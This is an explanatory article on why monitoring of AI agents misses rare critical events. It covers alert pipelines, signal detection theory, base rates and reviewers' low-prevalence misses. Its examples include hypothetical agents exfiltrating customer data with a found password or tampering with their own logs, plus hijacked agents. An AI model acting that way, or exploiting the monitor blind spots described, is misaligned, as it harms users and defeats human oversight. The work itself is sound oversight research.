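# Detecting rare critical alerts among routine alerts in AI monitoring systems

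## How an alert reaches a person, and how detection is measured

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by using tools such as a code editor, a browser or a payment system. Companies that run many agents cannot have a person watch every action, so they use software called a monitor, often itself an AI model, to score the agents' behaviour and raise an alert when a score is high enough. A person then decides what to do. Most alerts are routine and need no urgent action. A few concern a critical event, which is so harmful that someone must act on it at once, such as an agent copying customers' data to an outside server. The same people review both kinds of alert and can overlook the critical ones among the routine ones.

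Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that no mature infrastructure yet exists for monitoring agents at the volume companies deploy them, whereas the computer security industry has had decades to work out what to record and which threats to look for. Much of the evidence on how alerts reach people therefore comes from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers and networks for attacks.

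At a hypothetical company, AI agents run 1,000,000 sessions a week. A session is one task, from the first instruction to the last action. Twenty of those sessions are critical. The monitor flags 90% of the critical sessions and 0.5% of the rest, and the staff can review 400 alerts a week.

### The path of one session

Suppose that in one of the twenty critical sessions, an engineer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent finds a password in a configuration file, uses it to open the customer database, and copies part of the data to an outside server.

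The system first has to log the session, including the instructions, the model's reasoning, the tools it used and what they returned. No later step can make up for a gap in this record, and gaps are likely. In Srikumar and Nguyen's example of a bank whose agents sign up new clients, keeping every model call, reasoning step and tool call would cost too much to be practical, and the data are held by several parties that do not share them.

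The monitor reads the log and gives the session a score, say 87 out of 100. The system compares the score with a threshold, say 80. If the score had been 79, the system would have archived the session with the other unflagged ones. At 87, the session becomes an alert, and the system gives it a severity level, which determines who is told, how, and how fast they must respond. An alert at the top level might ring somebody's phone, while the others wait in a queue.

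Analysts in security operations centres usually work in tiers. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes a first tier that sorts incoming alerts, a second that investigates and escalates incidents, and a third that does forensic work and hunts for threats. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 practitioners from seven centres. Analysts said that to investigate an alert, they searched their tools to find out whether the activity was still going on and which processes were running on the server. A reviewer of the coding agent's session would want to know whether anyone had authorised the use of the database, and who owned the outside server. The reviewer then either acts (stops the agent, cancels the password, calls the incident team) or closes the alert.

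All of this takes time, and the harm may continue meanwhile. Srikumar and Nguyen mention that in March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it.

### Four points at which a critical event can be lost

**Never flagged.** Events that the monitor fails to flag never enter the alert queue, so studying the queue alone cannot reveal them. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, could count such cases because the security team of an American supercomputing centre gave them both 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 and separate forensic reports on successful attacks. Eleven attacks succeeded in those years, and the network alerts missed four. Account owners discovered two of those, and other tools or outside parties found the other two. Attackers who scanned other machines tended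 to set off alerts, while those who took a few credentials or sent a small number of phishing emails did not. The sample is small, comes from one unusually open network, and includes only attacks that somebody eventually found.

A flagged alert may still go unread. Ndichu and colleagues define an "uninvestigated rate" as the share of alerts on which no analyst makes any decision. They report that analysts under a heavy load skim by severity or write rules that suppress whole classes of alert. At the supercomputing centre, an automatic blocking system handled 45% of the alerts in the later part of the study. That still left a team of nine with about 13,800 a day, too many to read one by one.

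**Read but not recognised.** The reviewer opens the alert, has the evidence on the screen, and takes it for routine. This loss is hard to find in records because a wrongly closed alert looks just like a rightly closed one. In one attack at the supercomputing centre, the attacker got into a server at 03:42, and the first alert came at 03:44. An analyst recognised the attack and cut the server off at 07:11. By then the server had set off 1,100 alerts, against an average of 0.14 per machine over a four-hour period. Yang and colleagues do not report whether anyone had opened one of those alerts earlier, so the delay of about three and a half hours may have happened because nobody read the alerts or because someone read them and did not recognise the attack.

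**Recognised but not acted on.** In 2013 attackers stole card data from the American retailer Target. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, a newly installed tool detected the malware, and the security centre in Bangalore escalated the alarm to the one in Minneapolis, which took no action. Staff had switched off the tool's automatic deletion of malicious files, and Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the security team may have distrusted it. The case fits this category imperfectly, because staff in Bangalore recognised enough to escalate the alarm but those in Minneapolis may have judged it false. When several teams handle an alert in turn, any of them can fail to recognise it.

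The end-to-end detection rate is the share of critical events that get past all four points. If 90% of the events reaching each point got past it, the end-to-end rate would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. The invented company would then detect about 13 of its 20 critical sessions. Its monitor's 90% detection rate covers only the first point.

### False alerts and true but minor ones

Routine alerts come in two kinds, and people who complain about "false positives" often mean both. The first is the false alert, where the event the monitor looks for did not happen. One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues about a customer who sold a "drop table", a piece of furniture whose name is also a database command that deletes data. Every sale set off an alarm for an attack on the database.

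A true but minor alert correctly reports what happened, but nobody needs to act on it urgently. One kind is what security analysts call a "benign trigger", where the rule matches correctly but the organisation has a legitimate reason for the behaviour. Outdated versions of Java are a common source. They are a real weakness, and the tool identifies them correctly, but many companies keep them because old systems depend on them. One analyst in a study by Alahmadi and colleagues put the share of false positives at 99%, and the researchers concluded that most of these were benign triggers. An alert about a failed attack is also minor, because the attack was malicious but did no damage. For AI agents, the nearest equivalents would be an agent that opens a restricted file with its owner's permission, and a user who asks for something forbidden and is refused.

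Yang and colleagues found that, of 14.4 million alerts at the supercomputing centre between December 2020 and July 2022, at least 49% were benign triggers and 27% came from failed attacks. They could not explain another 24%. Only 1,114 alerts, or 0.01%, came from successful attacks, and there were only three such attacks: the 03:42 attack produced 1,101 of the alerts (1,100 about the server and one about the attacker's own address), and two others produced the remaining 13.

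Both kinds of routine alert are noise to a reviewer looking for the critical event, because they take up attention and lead to no urgent action. The true but minor alert may well be harder to dismiss, because it resembles a critical one. One analyst said of benign activity that "it just manifests in the same way as particular malware would". A monitor's measured accuracy also depends on how its owner counts these alerts. If every correctly matched rule counts as a success, a monitor can score very well and still bury the one critical session among routine alerts.

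Noise in this sense can still be worth keeping. About a month before the 03:42 attack, the same attacker scanned the centre's machines on five separate days and set off five alerts. None called for an emergency response, but together they were early evidence that the attacker was interested in the network.

### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory, the standard way to measure how well a person or machine picks out signals from noise, comes from radar. Radar operators had to decide whether a mark on a screen was an aircraft or interference. Engineers had worked out the mathematics of that decision by 1954, and that year psychologists adopted it for psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive. David Green and John Swets wrote the classic treatment, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966). They objected that older methods mixed up how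 well a person can tell a signal from noise with how readily that person says "yes". According to Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, the theory applies to any area of psychology in which someone must tell two types of stimuli apart. The same mathematics applies to a machine's scores.

Each decision has four possible outcomes, which NYU's *Signal Detection Theory* illustrates with a radiologist who examines a scan for a tumour. If there is a tumour, "yes" is a hit and "no" is a miss. If there is none, "yes" is a false alarm and "no" is a correct rejection. In monitoring, the detection rate is the share of critical events that are hits, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-critical events that the monitor flags.

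Now picture the monitor's scores as two bell curves on one line, one for ordinary sessions and one for critical sessions. The critical curve lies further to the right, since those sessions score higher on average, but the curves overlap: some harmless sessions look alarming and some critical ones look dull. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is the discriminability, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime". The criterion is the point on the line above which the answer is "yes"; for a machine it is called the threshold. In Appalachian State University's *Theory of Signal Detectability*, the hit rate is the area of the signal curve above the criterion and the false-alarm rate is the area of the noise curve above it. This gives the formula that the University of Birmingham teaches:

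d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve.

Take d′ = 2, with the noise curve centred on 0, the signal curve centred on 2, and the criterion midway at 1. The criterion then lies one standard deviation below the average signal, and 84% of a bell curve lies above such a point. It also lies one standard deviation above the average noise, where 16% of the curve remains. The detector catches 84% of signals, misses 16%, and flags 16% of the noise. Moving the criterion changes all three figures:

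| Criterion (d′ = 2 throughout) | Signals detected | Signals missed | Noise flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, at the average of the noise | 98% | 2% | 50% |
| 1, midway | 84% | 16% | 16% |
| 2, at the average of the signals | 50% | 50% | 2% |
| 2.58 | 28% | 72% | 0.5% |

Every row describes the same detector. A more lenient criterion reduces misses but increases false alarms, so comparing the rates alone can be misleading. McMaster University's worked example has a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, which gives a d′ of 1.96. This is almost the same ability as a detector with rates of 84% and 16%, but with a slightly stricter criterion.

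The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every position of the criterion. A detector with d′ = 0 flags signals and noise at equal rates, so its curve is a straight diagonal. The larger d′ is, the more the curve bows towards the top left corner, where the detector finds every signal and raises no false alarms. People often sum up the curve by the area under it, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen signal scores higher than a randomly chosen piece of noise. At d′ = 2 that chance is 92%, but the same detector finds only 28% of signals when its false-alarm rate has to stay at 0.5%. Monitors that look for rare events have to work at the far left edge of the curve, and the area gives little information about performance there.

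Changing the threshold only moves a monitor along its ROC curve, and reaching a higher curve takes better evidence. Two independent sources of evidence, each with a d′ of 2, combine to give √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8, which raises detection from 84% to 97% at the same false-alarm rate of 16%. Two monitors that read the same transcript are not independent, so adding the second will help less. Context can also serve as evidence. In the study by Alahmadi and colleagues, one security team saw a flood of unusual network traffic that even the networking staff at the next desks could not explain. It came from a new security tool that nobody had told them about. A note about the installation would have let the team distinguish this traffic from an attack without using a stricter threshold, which would also have suppressed alerts for any attack that looked similar.

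The invented company's monitor catches 90% of critical sessions and has a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. If its scores follow two bell curves of equal width, its d′ is 1.28 + 2.58 = 3.86. Real scores often don't follow such curves, and then it is safer to measure the ROC curve directly. By the standard of the worked case this is a very good monitor, but it still misses two of the twenty critical sessions each week. Lowering the threshold enough to catch one of them would raise the false-alarm rate to about 1.3%, and routine alerts would rise from about 5,000 a week to about 13,500. The reviewers can read only 400 alerts a week, and they form a second detector with its own d′ and criterion.

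## Calculating what rarity does to an alert queue

Each week the invented company's monitor flags 18 of the 20 critical sessions and about 5,000 of the others. Its precision, the share of alerts that concern a critical event, is therefore 18 out of about 5,018, or 0.36%. A reviewer who opens an alert at random has about a 1 in 279 chance of finding a critical event.

### Precision from Bayes' rule

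The detection rate is the probability of an alert given a critical session. A reviewer needs the reverse, the probability of a critical session given an alert. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, converts one into the other. With p for the prevalence, it gives:

precision = (p × detection rate) ÷ (p × detection rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate)

For the company, p × detection rate is 0.00002 × 0.9, or 18 sessions in a million. The other term, 0.99998 × 0.005, is about 5,000 in a million.

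*Deconstructing Cross-Entropy for Probabilistic Binary Classifiers* sets out an "odds form" of the rule, which makes the reason for the low precision easier to see. Before the monitor scores a session, the odds that it is critical are 20 to 999,980, or about 1 to 50,000. A critical session is 180 times as likely as a routine one to set off an alert (90% divided by 0.5%). Multiplying the earlier odds by this likelihood ratio gives new odds of about 1 to 278, so the session is still almost certainly routine even though the alert is strong evidence.

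The same monitor, with the same two rates, has a very different precision where critical events are more common:

| Prevalence | Critical sessions per million | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | 99.4% |
| 10% | 100,000 | 95% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 65% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 15% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1.8% |
| 0.002% (the company) | 20 | 0.36% |

Developers tend to test detectors under conditions near the top of this table. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) audits eleven evaluations of detectors of compromised or abnormal agents. A hijacked agent follows instructions an attacker has planted in something it reads, such as a web page or an email. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples in the mixed test sets, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

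The researchers then tested their own detectors and used the formula above to calculate precision at lower attack rates. One detector, which uses the tools an agent calls and ten features of its behaviour, had an area under the ROC curve of 0.879. Its precision was 7.6% when 2% of sessions contained attacks, or about twelve false alerts for every true one, and 0.4% when 0.1% of sessions did. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a similar drop for a detector of failed agent runs. The detector's precision was 97% to 99% on test data in which 87% of runs had failed, but would be about 25% if 5% of runs failed and 6% if 1% did.

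To reach a precision of 10% without losing any detections, the company can allow only 162 false alerts alongside the 18 true ones. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 0.5% to about 0.016%, roughly a thirtieth of its present value. On the bell-curve model, d′ would have to rise from 3.86 to about 4.9. Raising the detection rate would hardly help. A monitor that caught all 20 critical sessions at the present false-alarm rate would have a precision of 0.40%. Halving the false-alarm rate instead, while still catching 18, would raise precision to 0.71%.

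False-alarm rates as low as 0.016% are hard to measure. One of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested, which reads the full text of each session, flagged none of the 825 harmless sessions in the test. With so few sessions, its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. At the company's prevalence, a rate that high would give a precision of about 0.4%, so a detector with no false alarms in the test could still produce a queue as bad as the company's current one. A tester would need about 18,500 harmless sessions without a false alert to be reasonably sure that the rate was below 0.016%.

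### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied this reasoning to systems that watch computers and networks for break-ins. Axelsson published a later version as *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The base-rate fallacy is the habit of ignoring prevalence when judging a probability. Axelsson's example is a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

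His hypothetical installation was small, with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. He assumed that it would produce 1,000,000 log entries a day and suffer two intrusions, each affecting ten entries. He took the figure of ten from an earlier study of the traces that intrusions left in one operating system's logs. Intrusions would therefore affect twenty entries in a million, the same prevalence as in the invented company.

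With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, a detector that caught every intrusion would have a precision of 66%. One that caught 70% of them would have a precision of 58%, so even a large difference in detection has little effect on precision. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, precision drops to about 2% for the detector that catches everything. Axelsson treated each group of ten entries as one event, which gave 100,000 events a day, so this detector would raise about 100 false alarms a day and two real ones. A security officer might have time to look at 102 alarms, but Axelsson thought that by then no one would care about them.

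Axelsson therefore concluded that a useful detector needed a false-alarm rate below 1 in 100,000 events, or less than one false alarm a day. That requirement rests partly on his guess that an officer could tolerate false alarms making up about half of the total. He knew of no experiments on this in computer security and relied on research from settings such as power stations, paper mills and large ships. In those settings, most operators seemed likely to stop trusting a device well before false alarms reached that share.

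He compared the requirement with published test results and found that several detectors had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high. Detectors that looked for unusual behaviour did worst, although a few systems came close to meeting the requirement. One of these performed best in an evaluation for DARPA, the American defence research agency, but he could not get the data to check whether the evaluation's simulated traffic resembled a real network's.

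Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise intrusions. He saw no reason for the problem to ease, since faster computers would log more activity and intrusions were unlikely to increase as quickly. Ndichu and colleagues still describe this constraint as a primary cause of alert fatigue in security operations centres. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) contrasts a reported workload of about 14 alerts an hour with the 442,000 false positives it calculates for techniques in the research literature.

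### More alerts than the staff can open

The company's staff can review 400 of the week's 5,018 alerts, or about 8%. If they pick alerts at random, they will open an average of 400 × 18 ÷ 5,018, or 1.4, of the 18 critical ones. In roughly 22% of weeks, they will open none. Reviewing alerts in order of arrival gives the same average, unless critical sessions happen to arrive at times when their alerts are more likely to be reviewed.

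So the monitor catches 90% of critical sessions, but people see only about 7% of them. The end-to-end detection rate is at most that 7%, because reviewers may not recognise and act on every critical alert they open. Reviewing the whole queue would take more than twelve times the present staff. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same problem in network security, where acting on every signal costs too much and ignoring the signals makes the system useless. It proposes a "waiting-time" policy for responding to signals. The invented company could also raise the threshold, or rank its alerts so that the 400 it opens include more critical ones than a random sample would.

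Even with more reviewers, 99.64% of the alerts in the queue would be routine, which affects what a reviewer should decide about each one.

### The ideal observer's criterion

In the calculations above, rarity lowers precision but leaves the detection rate at 90%. However, anyone who can choose the criterion has a reason to make it stricter when critical events are rare, and a stricter criterion misses more of those events.

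Consider a reviewer with one alert open, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Saying "critical" has an expected cost equal to the probability that the event is routine, multiplied by the cost of a false alarm. Saying "routine" has an expected cost equal to the probability that the event is critical, multiplied by the cost of a miss. The reviewer should say "critical" whenever the second figure is larger. Using the odds form of Bayes' rule to replace those probabilities gives a minimum likelihood ratio for the evidence:

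minimum likelihood ratio = ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

*Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* (Maniscalco, Charles and Peters, 2024) gives a more general version, with a separate reward for each of the four possible outcomes. In its example, one stimulus appears half as often as another, so an observer who wants to be right as often as possible should report the rarer one only when the evidence for it is at least twice as strong. If only 1% of cases are critical and the two errors are equally bad, the evidence must be at least 99 times as likely to appear in a critical case as in a routine one to justify reporting a critical case.

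For bell curves of equal width, the criterion lies at d′/2 + ln(minimum likelihood ratio)/d′, measured from the average of the routine cases. With d′ = 2 and equal costs, the results are:

| Prevalence | Minimum likelihood ratio | Criterion | Critical cases missed | Routine cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 9 | 2.1 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 99 | 3.3 | 90% | 0.05% |

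At 1% prevalence even the best possible criterion misses nine critical cases in ten.

In a set of 10,000 cases, of which 100 are critical, an observer who keeps the criterion that was best at 50% prevalence catches 84 of the critical cases but raises about 1,570 false alarms. With the 16 misses, that is nearly 1,590 errors. The ideal observer, who uses the stricter criterion, makes 95 errors, of which 90 are misses and 5 are false alarms. An observer who called every case routine without looking would make 100 errors, for an overall accuracy of 99%, compared with the ideal observer's 99.05%.

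A company that judges its reviewers by the share of alerts they classify correctly is therefore rewarding them for missing most critical events. Maniscalco and colleagues point out that a criterion is optimal only for a particular goal, and overall accuracy is a poor goal when one kind of error does far more harm than the other. Suppose a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm. At 1% prevalence, the ideal observer still misses 56% of the critical cases. If a miss is 99 times as harmful, the minimum likelihood ratio returns to 1, and the miss and false-alarm rates both return to 16%. If the observer's ability stays the same, only treating misses as much more harmful lowers the miss rate. Better evidence also lowers it. With d′ = 4 and both errors equally harmful, the ideal observer at 1% prevalence misses about 20% of critical cases.

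The relevant prevalence for the company's reviewers is the 0.36% in their queue. The monitor has made their task much easier by raising it to 180 times the prevalence among all sessions. Suppose their d′ for telling critical alerts from routine ones is 2, and they treat a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Under the ideal criterion, they would miss about 96.5% of the critical alerts they open. Since they open only 1.4 a week, they would recognise one critical session about every twenty weeks. To bring their miss rate back to 16%, they would have to treat a miss as 278 times as bad as a false alarm. Real reviewers may not follow the ideal criterion this closely, but if they did, they would miss this many even when careful and rested.

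### What the calculations assume

The minimum likelihood ratio holds for any distribution of scores, but the miss rates in the table assume that routine and critical scores follow bell curves of equal width. Maniscalco and colleagues use this standard simplification. Critical events may well vary more than routine ones, because some are blatant and others subtle. If their curve were twice as wide, with the averages unchanged, the ideal observer at 1% prevalence would miss about 75% instead of 90%. Rarity would still cause most of the misses, but the exact miss rate is not reliable.

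The formulas also require the prevalence of critical sessions, which no real company knows. The size of the queue is little help in estimating it. With 5 critical sessions a week, the monitor would raise about 5,004 alerts, and with 80, it would raise about 5,072. Precision would be about sixteen times higher in the second case (1.4% rather than 0.09%), but the reviewers' workload would look almost the same.

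The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because it depends on what the harmless sessions are like. At a 2% attack rate, the detector with 7.6% precision in the tests by Abbasi and colleagues would have had 11.7% if all the harmless sessions had been ordinary, and 3.9% if all had been "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. The researchers also ran AlignmentCheck, a monitor that Meta released, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the underlying model. It flagged 3.8% of the harmless sessions in one benchmark and 31.3% in another. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 32% on the first and 5.4% on the second.

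The number of false alerts also depends on what counts as one case. AlignmentCheck judges each step of a session and flags the whole session if any step looks wrong. Suppose the invented company's monitor worked that way, with 20 steps per session and a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per step. If the errors were independent, about 9.5% of harmless sessions would contain at least one false alarm, and false alerts would rise from 5,000 to about 95,000. A false-alarm rate is therefore hard to interpret unless whoever reports it states whether it applies to steps, sessions or something else. Axelsson raised the same difficulty about his own decision to treat ten log entries as one event.

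He also acknowledged that he had treated all intrusions as one kind, although some are harder to detect than others. The company's 90% detection rate has the same weakness. Its 20 critical sessions might consist of 15 in which an agent copies data and 5 in which an agent tampers with its own logs. A monitor that caught all the copying and 3 cases of tampering would still detect 90% of the critical sessions but miss 40% of the tampering. Each kind has its own prevalence and cost, and therefore its own ideal criterion. If the costs were equal, an ideal observer would need evidence of tampering to be about three times as strong as evidence of copying before acting on it, because tampering is a third as common.

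## Why reviewers miss rare targets

An ideal reviewer who considered a miss no worse than a false alarm would miss nearly all of the critical alerts in the company's queue. Real people may behave differently, and psychologists have tested this, mostly with images. In a typical experiment, people examine every case, and the experimenter changes only the share of cases that contain a target. People miss a larger share of the targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect.

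### The size of the effect in the laboratory

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked twelve people to look for a tool among pictures of other objects, which overlapped on a noisy background to imitate an X-rayed bag. Each person searched 200 displays where a tool appeared 50% of the time, 200 where it appeared 10% of the time and 2,000 where it appeared 1% of the time, and received points and feedback for their answers. They missed 7% of the tools at 50% prevalence and 30% at 1%, and answered "no tool" much faster when tools were rare. The 30% figure is based on only 240 tools, 20 per person. Wolfe's group got a similar result in 2007 with realistic X-ray images of luggage, where misses rose from 20% at 50% prevalence to 46% at 2%.

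Few laboratory studies test targets that appear less than 1% of the time, because people would have to search thousands of displays to see a handful of targets. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, used millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for forbidden items in luggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Another 30 kinds of item each appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found these only 27% of the time. The players were not trained screeners, and some of the rare items may have been harder to recognise, but the gap is very large.

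Mitroff points out that a particular sign of cancer can be far rarer than cancer itself. Similarly, the three alerts about log tampering in the earlier example would make up only 0.06% of the company's queue.

### Radiologists and airport screeners

Cancer is about as rare in breast screening as critical alerts are in the company's queue. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, slowly enough to leave the prevalence almost unchanged. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the cases showed cancer, and they missed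 12% of the cancers.

The images were the same, so their difficulty cannot explain the difference. However, the radiologists may have read more carefully in the special session, which would exaggerate the effect of rarity. *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, a researcher's account in Scientific American, estimates that rarity may cause about half of all misses in breast screening.

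However, Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* cites a laboratory study of radiologists by Gur and colleagues (2003) in which prevalence had no significant effect on how accurately readers detected disease.

Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) tested officers who had just finished training in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*. According to Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the officers searched five sets of bags, and only the fourth contained many forbidden objects. They were better at detecting the objects in that set, and they stayed better in the fifth, where the objects were rare again. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Peltier and Becker (2017) mention miss rates as high as 95% among working screeners, but without a comparison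 rate for when targets are common, that figure cannot show how many of the misses were due to rarity.

### A stricter criterion and a shorter search

The leading explanation, which Wolfe and Van Wert proposed in 2010, is that when targets are rare, people both want more evidence before they call something a target and give up sooner when they have not found one.

If people become stricter about reporting targets, false alarms should fall as misses rise, and experiments usually find this. The change should also reverse when targets are very common. Wolfe and Van Wert tested this using simulated baggage, with targets in 98% of bags. According to the abstract reproduced in *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (Schneier, 2010), people made more false alarms but did not answer "present" any faster. This makes it harder to explain the effect as people rushing to give the usual answer.

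People's beliefs about their own errors also shift the criterion. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025), people without medical training searched mammograms, 4% of which contained a cancer. After each block of images, some read false reports that they were missing about 40% of the cancers. They then missed fewer cancers and raised more false alarms than a group that received no reports, and d′ did not change significantly.

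Eye-tracking gives the most direct evidence that people search less when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects in each image as prevalence falls. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) reports that in one experiment at 10% prevalence, people had never looked at the target in 76% of their misses. Peltier and Becker also found that, among 141 students, those who searched longer before answering "absent" were much more accurate when targets were rare (correlation 0.79).

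Yet making people slow down does not solve the problem. Wolfe's group gave people "speeding tickets" for answering too fast, but the miss rate stayed high. Fleck and Mitroff suggest that people may have avoided the penalty by waiting before they began to search, which would not have helped them find more targets.

The balance between the two causes probably depends on the task. Wolfe reports that radiology researchers traditionally divide misses into three roughly equal groups: the reader never looked at the target, looked at it for less than about half a second, or looked at it longer and still did not report it. So in about two-thirds of misses, the reader did look at the target. Someone reviewing alerts could similarly miss a critical one by never opening the log of the agent's tool calls, or by reading the line that shows the outside server and deciding that it is harmless.

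### Motor habit

Fleck and Mitroff suspected that people often see the rare target, but only after pressing the "absent" key out of habit. They had twenty young adults look for a tool among 3 to 18 objects, with the tool present in 50%, 10% or 2% of displays. Half of the participants could correct their last answer by pressing another key during the next display.

| Prevalence | Missed, no correction allowed | Missed, after corrections | False alarms, no correction allowed | d′, no correction allowed |
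|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% | 0.70% | 3.7 |
| 10% | 19% | 10% | 0.22% | 3.7 |
| 2% | 31% | 10% | 0.06% | 3.7 |

Letting people correct their responses removed most of the rise in misses. Even people who couldn't make corrections responded an average of 161 milliseconds more slowly after missing a rare target than on the display before it. Nobody had told them they were wrong, so they had apparently noticed the mistake on some of those trials.

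The d′ values in the table are calculated from the group averages, using the formula given earlier. They hardly vary, as expected if only the criterion changed, although each false-alarm rate is based on fewer than ten errors. The figures are also evidence against a shorter search being the only cause. If people had only examined less of each display, false alarms should have fallen by roughly the same proportion as hits, but between 50% and 2% prevalence, hits fell by about a quarter and false alarms by about nine-tenths. These data can't distinguish a stricter criterion from a habit of pressing "absent", however, because d′ and the criterion are calculated from people's answers, which don't show what they saw.

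Later work has not supported motor habit as the main cause. Peltier and Becker write that two other teams failed to replicate the correction result, and that Mitroff himself later reported a low-prevalence effect. The original evidence was also weak because the correction group had only ten people. Misses rose from 4% to 10%, an increase that was not statistically significant but could still have been real.

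Fleck and Mitroff doubted that the habit mattered in radiology, where a reader spends 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. Their own participants averaged less than three seconds. The habit is just as unlikely to explain many misses by a reviewer who investigates each alert for several minutes. But a reviewer who closes alerts in bulk from a list of titles works at a speed much closer to the participants'.

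### Moving displays

Some monitoring is continuous, with no separate cases to judge. A sonar operator, or someone watching agents' actions scroll past, responds when a target appears and otherwise keeps watching. These observers never answer "absent", so they can't give that answer too early. If most misses happen because people stop searching too soon, rarity should have a smaller effect on misses in this kind of monitoring.

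Becker and colleagues tested this online, with 193 people in the final sample. One group saw still displays of 24 letter-like shapes, each display shown for six seconds whatever the person did. The other group watched similar shapes drift across the screen for 24 minutes. In each group, some people searched at 10% prevalence and the rest at 40%. Detection was worse overall in the moving display, but rarity reduced detection by a similar amount in both groups. In a second experiment, everyone looked for two letters at once, one appearing at 10% prevalence and the other at 40%. People missed the rarer letter more often, even though any decision to stop searching would have affected both letters.

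Becker and colleagues prefer to explain this by an "activation threshold", the strength of signal an item needs before it attracts attention. If the threshold is higher for a rare target, people look past it even when they have plenty of time. A stricter criterion for the rare letter could also explain part of the result.

Other experiments with continuous displays mostly had similar results. Becker and colleagues describe work from the 1960s in which Colquhoun and Baddeley showed people arrays of circles that changed automatically and asked them to respond when one circle was slightly larger. People missed more of the larger circles when they were rare. A more recent experiment with shapes that changed colour found no effect of prevalence, but even when its targets were more common, they were visible for only a small part of the time.

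### The 2026 meta-analysis and the effect of feedback

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. Each comparison was between a low target prevalence (1% to 30%) and one of about 50%. They measured the difference between the two conditions in standard deviations, using Hedges' g.

The criterion was much stricter at low prevalence than at medium prevalence. The average difference (medium minus low) was −1.80 (95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46), where a negative number means a stricter criterion at low prevalence. Discriminability did not change reliably, with an average difference of 0.13 and an interval that included zero. The criterion shifted more when the gap in prevalence was larger. Professionals and novices did not differ significantly.

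Feedback after every answer was associated with a shift towards strictness that was larger by 0.97, more than half the average effect. Caruso and colleagues suggest this is because, when targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that "absent" was right, which strengthens the expectation that the next case will be empty too. Judging by the figures, people also became stricter without feedback, but less so. Feedback summaries after each block of trials made no reliable difference, though all the evidence on them came from one publication.

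The finding about feedback is less secure than the main result. Caruso and colleagues ran 24 regressions to see what altered the effects, and only two gave significant results, when about one would be expected by chance. The confidence interval for feedback runs from 0.08 to 1.86, so the true difference could be tiny. Some experiments that directly compared feedback with no feedback do support the finding. In one, cited by Caruso and colleagues, novices and experts looked for cancerous cells among images of blood cells. Both groups became stricter at low prevalence when they received feedback, and neither shifted significantly without it.

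The exact size of the main effect is also uncertain. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when studies with weak results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues could use fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria, because the others did not report enough data. Most studies set low prevalence at 2% to 5%, well above the company's 0.36%. These problems are unlikely to reverse the direction of the shift.

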